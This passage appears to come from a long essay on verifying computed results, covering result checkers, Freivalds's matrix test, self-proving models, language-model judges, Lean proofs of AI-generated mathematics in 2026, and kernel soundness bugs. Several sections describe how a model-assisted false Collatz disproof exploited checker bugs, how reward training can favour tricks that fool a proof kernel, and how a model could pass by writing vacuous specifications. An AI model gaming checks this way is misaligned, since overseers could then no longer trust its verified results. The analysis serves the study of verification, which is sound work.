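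Checkers can be much shorter than the programs they check. This program has 900 lines and its checkers have 130. Another LEDA program, which pairs up as many neighbouring points as possible, has 280 lines and a 26-line checker. McConnell and colleagues say that checkers should be simple enough for any programmer to get right, which seems a little optimistic. A checker for a sorting program, for instance, has to confirm that the output contains the same items as the input, or it will accept a sorted list with half the items missing. *Does Your Result Checker Really Check?* (2004) describes applying formal methods to several LEDA checkers and finding a logical flaw in one. Rizkallah, in *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*, describes machine-checked proofs that such checkers are correct, which is more realistic than proving the programs themselves correct.

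Some certificates depend on conditions that the checker doesn't test. To look up a number in a sorted list, a program can compare it with the middle entry, discard the half that can't contain it, and repeat. If the number isn't there, the certificate is the two neighbouring entries it would fall between. This proves the number is missing only if the list is sorted, and checking that would require reading the whole list, which the method is designed to avoid.

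### Asking the program more questions

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan had earlier developed *result checkers* for ordinary programs that supply no certificate. A checker can run the program on other inputs and compare the answers. It accepts with high probability if the program is right on every input, and rejects with high probability if the program is wrong on the input being checked. If the program is right on that input but wrong on others, the checker may accept or reject.

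One of their checkers is for programs that decide whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their points. Suppose the program's answer is that graphs G and H are different. The checker tosses a coin to choose one of them, renames its points at random, and runs the program again to test whether the result is the same as G. If G and H are different, a correct program's answer always shows which one the checker chose. If they are the same, renamed copies of the two look alike, so any answer is wrong half the time. A program that had wrongly reported that the graphs were different would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds.

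Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an *interactive proof*. *iSMC* (2026) applies the idea to model checking, which determines whether a system's design has a required property. According to the paper, interaction reaches its full power only when the checker makes random choices, as with the coin here.

McConnell and colleagues criticize Blum and Kannan for allowing checkers to be complicated while still assuming that the checkers are correct. But people can use a result checker on a program they can't modify.

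### A random check of a matrix product

In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a random check that is short enough to do by hand. Take these matrices, with a semicolon between rows:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8]

Somebody claims that the product of two matrices A and B is C = [19 22; 43 51], but the last entry should be 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. To test the claim without working out AB, we choose a vector *x* of random 0s and 1s, multiply it by B, multiply the result by A, and compare this with C times *x*. If C is right, the two always agree.

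| *x* | B*x* | A(B*x*) | C*x* | Error exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

Two of the four vectors expose the error, and for matrices of any size, at least half do. If C is wrong, AB − C has a nonzero entry *d*, say in row *i* and column *j*. In row *i*, the two sides of the comparison differ by *d* times the *j*th number in *x*, plus terms that don't depend on that number. Changing the number from 0 to 1 changes this total by *d*, so the total can be zero for at most one of the two values.

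Each round therefore misses an error with probability at most ½, and 20 independent rounds all miss it with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or about 1 in 1,050,000. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices by the usual method takes *n*³ multiplications, while each round takes about 3*n*². For our small matrices, 20 rounds take far more work than multiplying again. But for matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion.

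Freivalds's bound applies to every pair of matrices and every wrong product, even one from a cheat who knows the method, provided that we choose the random vectors after seeing the product. An error rate estimated from tests, by contrast, depends on a fair sample of questions.

However, one in a million is the chance that the check misses an error, not the chance that an accepted product is wrong. Suppose only one in a million of a program's products is right. Twenty rounds could then let through about one wrong product for every right one. With 40 rounds, about one wrong product would get through for every million right ones. This matters for trained models that produce huge numbers of attempts, most of them wrong.

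### Whether passing the check is knowledge

Philosophers have argued about such checks mostly in connection with prime numbers. The Miller–Rabin test checks a candidate using *k* random numbers, and a number that isn't prime passes with a probability of at most 1/4ᵏ. Mathematicians don't accept passing the test as a proof that a number is prime, however large *k* is.

Don Fallis thinks mathematicians may have no good epistemic reason to reject probabilistic proofs, since they accept proofs that are incomplete, very long or partly done by computer. In *What Do Mathematicians Want?* (2002), he looked for an aim that would explain the difference and concluded that there may be no satisfying explanation.

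Easwaran (2009) suggests an explanation in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*. A proof is *transferable* if other experts can check it without taking the author's word for anything, and he argues that probabilistic proofs are not transferable. Suppose someone defends the wrong matrix product by publishing 20 vectors that it passed. She could have used only (0, 0) and (1, 0), which never expose the error, so her readers have to trust that she chose at random.

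In *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, Jackson (2009) replies that such arguments are transferable on any suitable definition. A reader can toss her own coins and run the check again, though she then relies on her own run, not the published one. In *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, Fallis accepts that the aims of the whole community matter, but denies that transferability explains why mathematicians completely reject probabilistic proofs.

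Another objection compares these checks to lotteries. Many philosophers think that someone with a ticket in a huge lottery doesn't know before the draw that it will lose, even though it almost certainly will. Hamami (2022), in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, argues that anyone who thinks a probabilistic proof alone can give mathematical knowledge must also accept that the ticket holder can know from the odds alone that the ticket will lose.

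Freivalds's check does seem to differ from long multiplication, which can't give a wrong answer if it is carried out perfectly. Even when the check is carried out perfectly, there is a small chance that it will accept a wrong product. So the mathematics supports only the conclusion that a wrong product would almost certainly have failed the check. That may be enough for someone who needs to decide whether to use the product, even if it doesn't count as knowledge.

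### When the machine is likelier to fail than the check

Suppose, for illustration, that a machine has a one-in-a-billion chance of making a mistake while running the check. After 30 rounds, the chance of missing an error through bad luck is also about one in a billion, so the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most about two in a billion. Another 30 rounds would make bad luck negligible, but the chance of accepting a wrong product could still be as high as about one in a billion because of the machine. Repeating the check on a different machine would then be more useful than adding rounds.

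Multiplying the matrices again on the same machine would not avoid this limit, and for large matrices it creates more opportunities for error. A random fault during Freivalds's check would usually make the two sides differ, so we would reject a right answer rather than accept a wrong one. *Probabilistic proofs*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, considers a primality test with at most a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of bad luck and points out that the Appel–Haken proof is significantly more complex in both its conventional and computer parts. *Should Mathematicians Play Dice?* grants that probabilistic methods may be more reliable in practice once we count mistakes in carrying them out, but defends mathematicians who reject them.

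So once bad luck is less likely to spoil a random check than a machine fault is to spoil an ordinary computation, the chance of error is a poor reason to prefer the ordinary computation. But the figure of 1/2³⁰ depends on the choices being really random, and computers usually calculate their "random" numbers by a fixed procedure. Fallis acknowledges this worry about the primality test in *more on probabilistic proofs*.

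### Opaque sources and simple checkers

None of these checks requires knowing how the source works, so the source can be a trained model. An early case is the 512-point cap set in eight dimensions, which the system FunSearch found in 2023 by scoring programs that a language model wrote. The set itself is the certificate that a cap set of this size exists, but it does not rule out a larger one.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, works in a similar way. One of its results concerns how many equal balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. For coins on a table, the answer is six. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 to 593. We only need the positions of the 593 balls to check that each touches the central one and that none of the 175,528 pairs overlap, though again this doesn't rule out 594.

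### Models that prove their own answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes how to train a *self-proving* model, which gives an answer and then tries to prove it to a fixed checker. People have written the checker for that specific task and proved it sound. The proof may involve several rounds of questions from the checker.

A greatest common divisor can be checked without trusting its source if it comes with a certificate. The greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, and the certificate is the pair −1 and 3, because −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, so it can't be greater than 6. The checker confirms that the sum is correct and that 6 divides both numbers.

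Amit and colleagues trained small transformers, with 6.3 million weights, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Answers with certificates | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for convincing the checker | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with certificates and steps of the calculation | 98.6% | 96.0% |

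The checker here never accepts a wrong answer, whatever the input and however powerful the source, even if the source knows the checker's code. This property is called soundness, and in general it allows a small probability of error. The guarantee that the model can convince the checker is weaker, because it covers only the average over a particular range of questions. A user can therefore rely on any answer that passes, but can't be sure in advance that the model's answer to her question will pass.

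A rejection is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. The model trained on answers with certificates failed to prove 39.7 per cent of its answers, but only 1.2 per cent of all its answers were wrong, so about 97 per cent of the rejected answers were right.

This is only a demonstration, since Euclid's method finds the divisor and the certificate without any training. Each task also needs its own model and checker. But Amit and colleagues point out that training with rewards from a checker has since spread to large language models. Such training can make a model right more often, but a user gets the guarantee for her own answer only if a sound checker examines it.

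### Answers without certificates

Most of what people ask language models has no certificate, meaning extra output that would let someone verify the answer. If a model forecasts a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow, nobody can check the forecast today, and tomorrow's weather won't settle whether 70 was the right figure. A doctor can test a diagnosis with a biopsy, but that requires new evidence from the patient, which no extra output from the model can replace. Software can confirm that every quotation in a summary appears in the original, but not that the summary is fair.

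A factual claim is often easy to look up. The *Communications of the ACM* opinion column *In Large Language Models We Trust?* argues that independent sources may be hard to find, because everything visible on the internet was in the training data. This seems too strong. A birth register is still evidence of somebody's birthday after a model has learned from it. The main problem is pages that repeat a model's mistakes, or whose mistakes the model has repeated. Looking up a claim always means trusting the register or the page, so it isn't a check in the sense that multiplying factors to verify a factorization is.

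### One model judging another

When there is no certificate, people often ask another language model whether an answer is right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that most research on verifying models' outputs either uses verification for training or assumes that the checker is correct. But a language model near the limit of its competence in a subject may reject a good argument or miss the flaw in a bad one, as *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains. The paper therefore claims no formal soundness for its method, in which one model questions another, and tests only whether the verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones in practice.

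A judge can be useful without being sound. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a judge approves 95 per cent of the right answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. It approves 855 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so the error rate among approved answers falls from 10 per cent to about 4.5 per cent.

But the judge's approval is testimony, because the reason to believe it is the judge's past accuracy. The 40 per cent figure comes from past questions and could be higher for new ones. It could also rise if developers train the answering model to win the judge's approval, whereas training could not help a model get a wrong divisor past Amit and colleagues' checker.

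Asking the judge 20 times also does not reduce the risk the way 20 rounds of Freivalds's check do, because a judge that has learned the same false fact as the answering model may approve the answer every time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* builds on earlier guarantees for people questioning a language model, and those guarantees assumed independent rounds. Using a different model as the judge helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes, as with the students' programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

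Some researchers want to train a checker that comes with a guarantee. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) sets a demanding standard, under which the checker must, for most problems, reject all faulty reasoning, including kinds it hasn't seen before, but may also reject some good reasoning. This guarantee assumes that new problems come from the same source as the training problems, while the soundness of a hand-written checker doesn't depend on where problems come from.

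A judge's objections can be more useful than its approval. If it points out that the third line of a calculation gives 7 × 4 as 27, the reader can confirm the mistake herself, however unreliable the judge is. She has no specific error to check if it only reports that it found no mistakes.

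## Machine-checked proofs and programs written by models

When one language model approves another's argument, the only reason to trust the approval is the judge's track record. But if the argument is in a formal language, a small program can check every step, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote it. Several of the AI companies' mathematical results of 2026 came with proofs in Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving programs correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). People have since debated whether the formal statements mean what they seem to mean and how easily somebody could fool the checker.

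### A statement, a proof and a kernel

Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program that helps people write formal proofs and then checks them. This is the step behind long multiplication for 17 × 24, written for Lean:

```
theorem split : 17 * (20 + 4) = 17 * 20 + 17 * 4 :=
  Nat.mul_add 17 20 4
```

The formal statement comes before `:=`, and the proof comes after it. `Nat.mul_add` is the theorem in Lean's library that *a* × (*b* + *c*) = *a* × *b* + *a* × *c* for all whole numbers. Lean's *kernel*, the fairly small program that does the final checking, looks up this theorem, puts in 17, 20 and 4, and compares the result with the statement. They match, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the statement ended in 17 * 5, the kernel would reject the proof.

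A long proof contains a huge number of such steps, and people and models seldom write them all out. They write short commands, such as one to simplify both sides of an equation, and a part of Lean much larger than the kernel works out the steps and passes them to the kernel to check. If this part makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result. Authors can skip a step by writing `sorry`, but Lean records this, so readers can find out whether a theorem depends on anything unproved.

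Authors can also write *metaprograms*, which run while Lean is reading a file. They are useful for adding new notation, but they can change what a line of text means or send a definition to the kernel without the usual checks. People who don't trust an author can therefore use a tool called Comparator. They write the statement in a separate file, and Comparator checks that the author's proof proves that statement.

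### Two ways to keep the trusted part small

*The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) compares two designs for proof assistants. A system meets the de Bruijn criterion if it stores every low-level step of a proof, so that a separate small program can check them later. Someone who distrusts the system can write her own checker, and then has to trust only that checker and the rules of logic. However, the stored proofs can be enormous.

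In 1972, Robin Milner found that storing proofs used too much memory in his proof assistant, Stanford LCF, which ran on a computer that could address little more than a megabyte. He designed the next version to store theorems but discard their proofs. To stop programs from passing off unproved statements as theorems, he made "theorem" a type of data that only the rules of inference can produce, just as a program that handles dates can refuse to create 31 February. This design, known as the LCF architecture, saves memory but leaves no record of the proof for a second checker, so a sceptic has to trust the kernel.

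Lean stores complete proofs and can export them, so other people have been able to write their own checkers. The main one, nanoda, is written in a different programming language from Lean's kernel.

As a further safeguard, Paulson wants people to be able to read the formal proof, because some sceptics won't be convinced by any program. A readable proof can also expose a wrong definition, when the steps don't go the way a mathematician expects.

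### The unit-distance counterexample

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. If 100 points form a square grid with unit spacing, there are 180 such pairs, 90 along the rows and 90 along the columns. For large *n*, rescaling the grid so that a more common distance becomes the unit gives more pairs. Mathematicians generally expected rescaled grids to be nearly the best possible, with the number of pairs growing only slightly faster than *n*.

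On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found arrangements that beat the expected limit by a fixed power of *n*. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) describe how mathematicians received the result in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*. On the day of the announcement, Noga Alon, Timothy Gowers and three colleagues posted a "short, digested, human-verified version" of the argument and traced its main ideas to earlier work. Will Sawin, one of the five, later worked out an explicit constant.

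Readers of that version could follow the argument themselves or rely on five experts who had, as they would with any other new theorem, so they didn't have to trust the model or a proof checker.

### Ten results and 218 definitions

On 1 August, OpenAI published ten more results, most of them on problems that had been open for decades. Each came with a Lean proof that contained no `sorry` and used only the three standard axioms of Lean's library. OpenAI also put the statements in separate files and set up Comparator to recheck the proofs with a second kernel. Kallel and El Louadi call this close to exemplary.

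The proofs come to 20.6 megabytes and the formal statements to 55.6 kilobytes, about 0.26 per cent of the total. A kernel can check that the proofs establish the statements, but someone who knows the subject still has to read the statements to check that they express the questions mathematicians asked.

Most of those 55.6 kilobytes are definitions. The 12 statement files contain 38 theorem statements and 218 definitions written specially for them. Definitions in Lean's library have usually had many users who would have noticed a mistake, but these have had none. The file on the closest vector problem, a question about grids of points that matters in cryptography, contains 40 of them, including those of a Turing machine and the complexity class NP. If that definition of NP were slightly wrong, the theorem would still be true, but it would be about a different class of problems.

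Such mistakes can be hard to see. Kallel and El Louadi's best example comes from Flyspeck, a careful formal proof that no packing of equal balls fills more than π/√18, or about 74 per cent, of space. A packing can fill slightly more than this fraction of a ball of radius *r* because of edge effects, so the statement allows an extra *c*/*r*. The same number *c* should work for all packings, but in 2017 a reader noticed that the blueprint for the proof lets *c* depend on the packing, which makes the claim weaker. The two versions differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a number *c*".

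A short statement in familiar terms is much safer. Computational Complexity reports that Anthropic put a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean around the start of September. However long that proof is, anyone who remembers school algebra could check the theorem's statement, which is that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2.

### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

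One of the ten August results is a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture. Mathematicians can build an object called a von Neumann algebra from any group, and the conjecture says that for certain infinite groups the algebra determines the group. These groups have to meet two conditions, one of which is that every element except the identity has infinitely many *conjugates*, roughly its counterparts elsewhere in the group. OpenAI claimed to have an infinite family of different such groups with the same algebra.

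Within a day, somebody published a critique claiming that OpenAI's groups fail this condition. A mathematician at OpenAI replied, and other people pointed out an apparent error in the critique's group theory. The critique seemed to be machine-written, and the institution it named appeared to exist only as a website. Some people asked language models which side was right. At the end of August, Kallel and El Louadi considered the question unresolved.

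They take this as a failure to check what the statement means, but I don't think their account quite supports that. They report that the formal statement includes the condition about conjugates and defines it in the standard way. The kernel accepted a proof that the groups in the Lean file meet this condition, which is the kind of question a kernel is supposed to settle. So the critique can be right about those groups only if the kernel accepted a false proof. It could also be right about the groups in OpenAI's written paper if they differ from the ones in the Lean file. The Lean proof narrows the dispute to a few questions that people can investigate separately.

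By 10 September, 18 assessments of the ten chapters had found no confirmed error that still stood in the main results, according to *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026). The chapter on Connes's conjecture had only one assessment, which was favourable. A mathematician named Zhou, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, had also published a separate pair of groups that would refute the conjecture. If Zhou's argument is right, the conjecture is false even if OpenAI's proof fails, but a single pair doesn't confirm OpenAI's stronger claim about an infinite family. The Sienickis organised the reviews and wrote some of them, so their summary isn't independent.

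Their account also shows that reviewers make mistakes. One reviewer objected that a formula in the chapter on quantum information had a probability the wrong way round. The reviewer had been working from text extracted from a PDF, and the extraction had dropped a bar over a letter, which turned the probability of failing into the probability of succeeding. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula but did not apply to the one in the paper.

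### More results than readers

Kallel and El Louadi worry more that the number of machine-checked results can grow much faster than the number of people who can read the statements. OpenAI reported a computing cost of less than $2,000 per problem. At that price, $1 million would pay for at least 500 results, leaving out the cost of failed attempts, which OpenAI didn't disclose. If, to use invented figures, the specialists in some field could spend 200 hours a year checking statements and each statement took 20 hours, they could check ten a year.

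They also point out that automatic checking removes a safeguard. Someone who reads a proof line by line will usually notice if the theorem doesn't make sense, because she has to understand the objects to follow the argument. When a kernel checks the proof instead, nobody will notice a problem with the theorem unless someone deliberately checks the statement. OpenAI describes the August proofs as "agent-reviewed" in its own records, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that no human expert checked the statements before publication.

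Later releases fit this pattern. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that putting the proof into Lean and checking it took 17 hours. When the paper was written later that month, mathematicians were still reviewing the 166-page report, partly to confirm that the Lean statement matched the claim.

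The largest release, on 6 October, consisted of 722 manuscripts claiming full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, according to DeMillo and Lipton's *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). OpenAI said that Lean had checked 162 of the manuscripts, which leaves 560, or 78 per cent, without a reported machine check. DeMillo and Lipton add that OpenAI soon withdrew or revised several manuscripts because of errors. They count this against automated proof, but if those manuscripts were all among the 560, the errors would be a reason to use Lean more.

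Kallel and El Louadi's evidence comes from two releases by one company, and mathematicians have read at least some of the August results. The Sienickis list papers by other mathematicians that reuse the method behind one result, and another paper that proves a stronger version of the theorem about the closest vector problem. But mathematicians chose which results to work on, and while they could probably look at every result at ten a month, they could not at 722.

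### Can a program check what a statement means?

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program could take over this task, even in principle. A program can compare a formal statement only with another formal statement. To check the Lean version of Connes's conjecture, someone would have to write a second formal version, and then we would have to ask whether that version is right. Eventually, a person has to judge whether a formal statement means what mathematicians meant. Kallel and El Louadi credit the idea to Fetzer, who made a similar point about programs and physical machines.

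This seems right about the last step, but programs can make that step much easier. Suppose a file has its own definition of a group whose elements have infinitely many conjugates. If the library already has a definition, someone could have Lean prove that the two are equivalent, and then nobody has to judge the new one. If it doesn't, they could have Lean prove that a group known to have the property satisfies the new definition and that every finite group fails it. A definition that passes these tests could still be wrong, but the tests would catch many of the most likely mistakes. The statement's author could supply these proofs along with the theorem, and a kernel could check them too.

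Kallel and El Louadi want journals to name whoever checked the formal statement and to credit that work separately from refereeing the proof. They also suggest giving each result one of four levels, from "kernel checked only" up to a published argument that the formal and informal statements agree. They place the August results at the second level, because OpenAI separated the statements for inspection, and they say the unit-distance result in effect reached the fourth without using Lean.

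### A false disproof that two checkers accepted

The Collatz conjecture concerns a calculation repeated on a positive whole number. If the number is even, halve it, and if it is odd, triple it and add 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has proved or disproved it.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof in Lean, produced with AI help. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it, but it was invalid because it relied on a bug in the kernel. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that the kernel builds helper definitions when an author defines a new type of data in terms of other types. The kernel did not check certain parameters that those definitions don't use, so an invalid expression could be hidden there. Three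 days after Kumar's publication, Kiran Gopinathan used the same bug to write a short proof of "False", a statement that is false by definition. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts this proof can accept a proof of any statement.

An author could not have written the invalid expression with the usual tools, so a metaprogram had to send it directly to the kernel. Comparator didn't help because it relied on the same kernel.

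This was one of several such bugs that people found that summer, often with the help of language models:

| Fixed | What the kernel failed to do | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Reject undefined variables in one kind of definition | Comparator was not affected |
| 28 July | Check unused parameters in some data types | The latest nanoda rejected the proof, but an older one accepted it |
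| 14 September | Give the same answer to a comparison whatever it had compared before | nanoda rejected the false proofs |
| 14 September | Reject an expression when it couldn't tell whether it was a proposition | nanoda accepted the false proof too |
| 14 September | Stop a 32-bit counter from overflowing | Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were not affected |

The counter bug is the same kind of mistake as the one in the Java loop that gave a negative sum, but it could occur only on a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol with finding the first bug in the table. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, found the three September bugs with the company's internal models and reported them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists a dozen changes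 to the kernel, including fixes for three more confirmed soundness bugs. One of these could also get past Comparator unless Comparator used a second checker.

The Sienickis note that the published files for OpenAI's August results specify Lean 4.32.0, which came before the first two fixes in the table. Neither they nor Kallel and El Louadi report any sign that the proofs exploit a bug. Anyone can recheck the proofs with a corrected kernel and an up-to-date nanoda, which takes computing time but no expertise in von Neumann algebras.

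### Did the two checkers share a blind spot?

DeMillo and Lipton say that nanoda missed the false Collatz disproof because of "shared architectural blind spots". They cite the Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?*, which reports that nanoda "somehow" failed to detect the error.

Lean's developers give a more specific explanation, and it contradicts DeMillo and Lipton. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug, and Kumar's proof got past it by exploiting an unrelated one. The kernel was missing a check that nanoda made, but nanoda didn't check a type's name in another kind of expression. Whoever or whatever built the proof had hidden the invalid part in an expression that would get past both checkers. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it a week before anyone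 reported the kernel's. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report.

So DeMillo and Lipton are wrong about the Collatz case, but they would have been right about one of the September bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) says that the kernel and nanoda accepted the same false proof when neither could determine whether an expression was a proposition. A third checker, lean4lean, does not seem to have had this bug, but it did have the kernel's Collatz bug because its developers had translated that part of the kernel's code into another language.

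Knight and Leveson's students made overlapping mistakes even though they worked separately, and some of Lean's checkers weren't written separately. The test page *Test "nat-rec-k-lie"* lists more than a dozen checkers that have been tested on one deliberately false proof. But one of them, nanobruijn, is a modified copy of nanoda, according to *Checker "nanobruijn"*, and two others are versions of the official kernel. The checkers on the list therefore give less protection than the same number of independent ones would.

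Using independent checkers also protects less against an attacker than against accidents. Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one false proof in a million, for unrelated reasons. Both would accept a proof with an accidental mistake about once in a trillion times. But somebody who knows both bugs can write a false proof that exploits both, and both checkers will accept it every time.

Lean's developers point out that the September bugs need deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from untrusted sources and not for people checking their own work. Language models are often untrusted sources. Training that rewards a model for every proof the kernel accepts also rewards any trick that gets a false proof accepted. Rute (2025) had warned Lean users in December 2025 that AI might exploit a real soundness bug, but said that such tricks had been rare so far. A checker's low failure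 rate on proofs by people who wanted to be right is poor evidence of how often it will fail on proofs from a system that has learned to get proofs accepted.

### DeMillo and Lipton's three objections

DeMillo and Lipton are two of the three computer scientists who argued in 1979 that nobody would believe machine-made proofs of programs. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, they call OpenAI's October release "industrial pollution" and make three objections to the idea behind it.

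One is about definitions. Euler's formula for solids with flat faces is *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and a picture frame gives 0. Euler assumed that solids have no holes or hollows, and mathematicians took another hundred years to find a definition that excluded the exceptions. DeMillo and Lipton expect models to make the same kind of mistake when translating a problem into Lean, and then to produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Kallel and El Louadi measured this problem, and nobody has a complete answer to it.

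Their next objection is that a checker is also a program, so somebody has to check it. They say that to believe a Lean proof, a mathematician has to trust the model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system. But she doesn't have to trust the model's reasoning, because the kernel checks the proof whatever produced it, and the translation matters only for the statement and its definitions. She does have to trust the kernel, compiler and operating system, which are the trusted base of any verified program. They also fear that one false theorem in a shared library could be used to prove others, since anything follows from a contradiction, and that more and more mathematics would then rest on it.

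Lean's defenders can give three answers, most of which appear in the developers' notes on the Collatz bug. Other people have written separate kernels, and getting an invalid proof past two of them took two bugs. The developers published a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report. And the mistake was in the kernel's code, not in the logic it implements, so nobody had to give up any mathematics. Because Lean keeps complete proofs, people can also recheck a whole library with a corrected kernel, which would reject any proof that depended on the bug.

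These answers are good, but each has a limit. Two kernels failed together on a current version in September. The hour began when somebody reported the bug, by which time Kumar's false disproof had been public for three days and the bug had existed for longer. Sound logic also doesn't help a user if the kernel she runs doesn't follow it. DeMillo and Lipton quote the promise on Lean's home page that its kernel "guarantees absolute correctness". These answers support only the weaker claim that a false theorem is unlikely to get past several up-to-date checkers and that people can remove it once somebody finds the bug.

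DeMillo and Lipton's last objection, which would apply even if the definitions and the checker were perfect, is that a proof nobody can read is useless because it transmits a single bit, "verified" or "not verified". Mathematicians value proofs for the methods and ideas they can reuse, and students learn from them. DeMillo and Lipton therefore challenge the AI companies to choose one theorem and send somebody to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society to explain the result and answer questions from the audience.

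DeMillo and Lipton may well be right about what mathematics is for, but that is separate from whether a theorem is true. Someone who needs to know that 17 × 24 is 408, or that a flight program never divides by zero, often wants to know only whether the claim is true. They also predict that a formal prover will always report failure for really interesting theorems, because mathematicians never finish refining their definitions, yet in the same article they complain that 162 manuscripts have passed. They made a similar prediction about programs in 1979. But the meeting they propose would be a good way to test a formal statement. A speaker who had to defend each definition before an audience of specialists would be doing the job that, in Kallel and El Louadi's view, nobody did in August.

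### Programs that come with proofs

A model can also write a program together with a proof that it meets a specification, and Lean can check the proof in the same way. The ten agents that wrote the compression library lean-zip did this. It matters much less here that nobody will read the proof, because few people want to learn anything from a proof about file compression. The difficulty of making sure the formal statement says what was intended matters more. Thousands of mathematicians may know what Connes's conjecture is supposed to say, but often the only people who know what a program is supposed to do are the team building it, and they may not have decided yet.

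Lean 4.34.0 includes an experimental notation for writing the specification inside the program. The programmer writes what must be true at the start after the word "requires" and what should be true at the end after "ensures", and can attach an invariant to each loop. Lean then works out what needs proving and tries to prove it automatically. In one example from the release notes, a program adds up a list of numbers. It requires the total to start at 0 and ensures that it ends as the sum of the list. The invariant is that the total so far equals the sum of the numbers already used. This is nearly the same as the proof about the loop that added the numbers from 1 to *n*.

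Another example in the notes doubles each number in a list and adds up the results. For the list 3, 8, 5, it returns 6 + 16 + 10 = 32. The specification requires only that the result be even. That is fine for demonstrating the notation, but a program that always returned 0 would also meet it. If a model wrote such a program and a proof that it met the specification, Lean would accept both. To exclude it, we would have to specify that the result is twice the sum of the list.

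A specification can also fail because no input can meet its requirements. Suppose somebody means to exclude empty lists but mistakenly requires a list's length to be both 0 and at least 1. Every program then satisfies the specification, because there is no permitted input on which it could go wrong, and the proof would be short and valid.

How to interpret a model's success rate at writing verified programs depends on who wrote the specifications. If people wrote them carefully and the model can't change them, each proof that Lean accepts is a real success, barring bugs in the checker. If the model also writes the specification, it could get a perfect score by requiring only that every result equal itself. A fair test therefore has to score the specification separately, for example by trying it on results already known to be right or wrong. For the list 3, 8, 5, a good specification of the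 doubling program should allow 32 and exclude 0, 16 and 33, but the weak one also allows 0 and 16.

Such tests find specifications that are too weak or that exclude the right answer, but only for cases that somebody thought of. They also don't show whether anybody wanted the numbers doubled. Kallel and El Louadi recommend that companies using machine-written code give named people time to review specifications, because this step is the most likely to be skipped unnoticed. Reviewing specifications takes far less reading than reviewing all the code, but the proof covers only what the specification mentions. If the specification for the doubling program doesn't mention deleting files or contacting other computers, Lean could accept the proof of a program that also did those things, provided that the language's model of the program leaves them out.

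## Sandboxing: limiting what an unverified program can do

People can run a program that has no proof, or whose proof doesn't cover all its effects, in a *sandbox*, an environment that restricts what it can read, change or contact. These restrictions apply whatever the program is for, but they provide no evidence that its output is true.

Suppose a building manager asks a language model for a program that averages temperature readings. Her file contains 18, 21, a blank and 24, so the correct average is 21, but the program treats the blank as 0 and gives 63 ÷ 4 = 15.75. She runs it in a sandbox where it can only read that file and print a number. The program changes nothing and contacts nobody, so the sandbox has worked as intended, but the answer is still wrong. If she turns up the heating because of that answer, no sandbox around the program could have prevented it.

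### Lampson's customer and service

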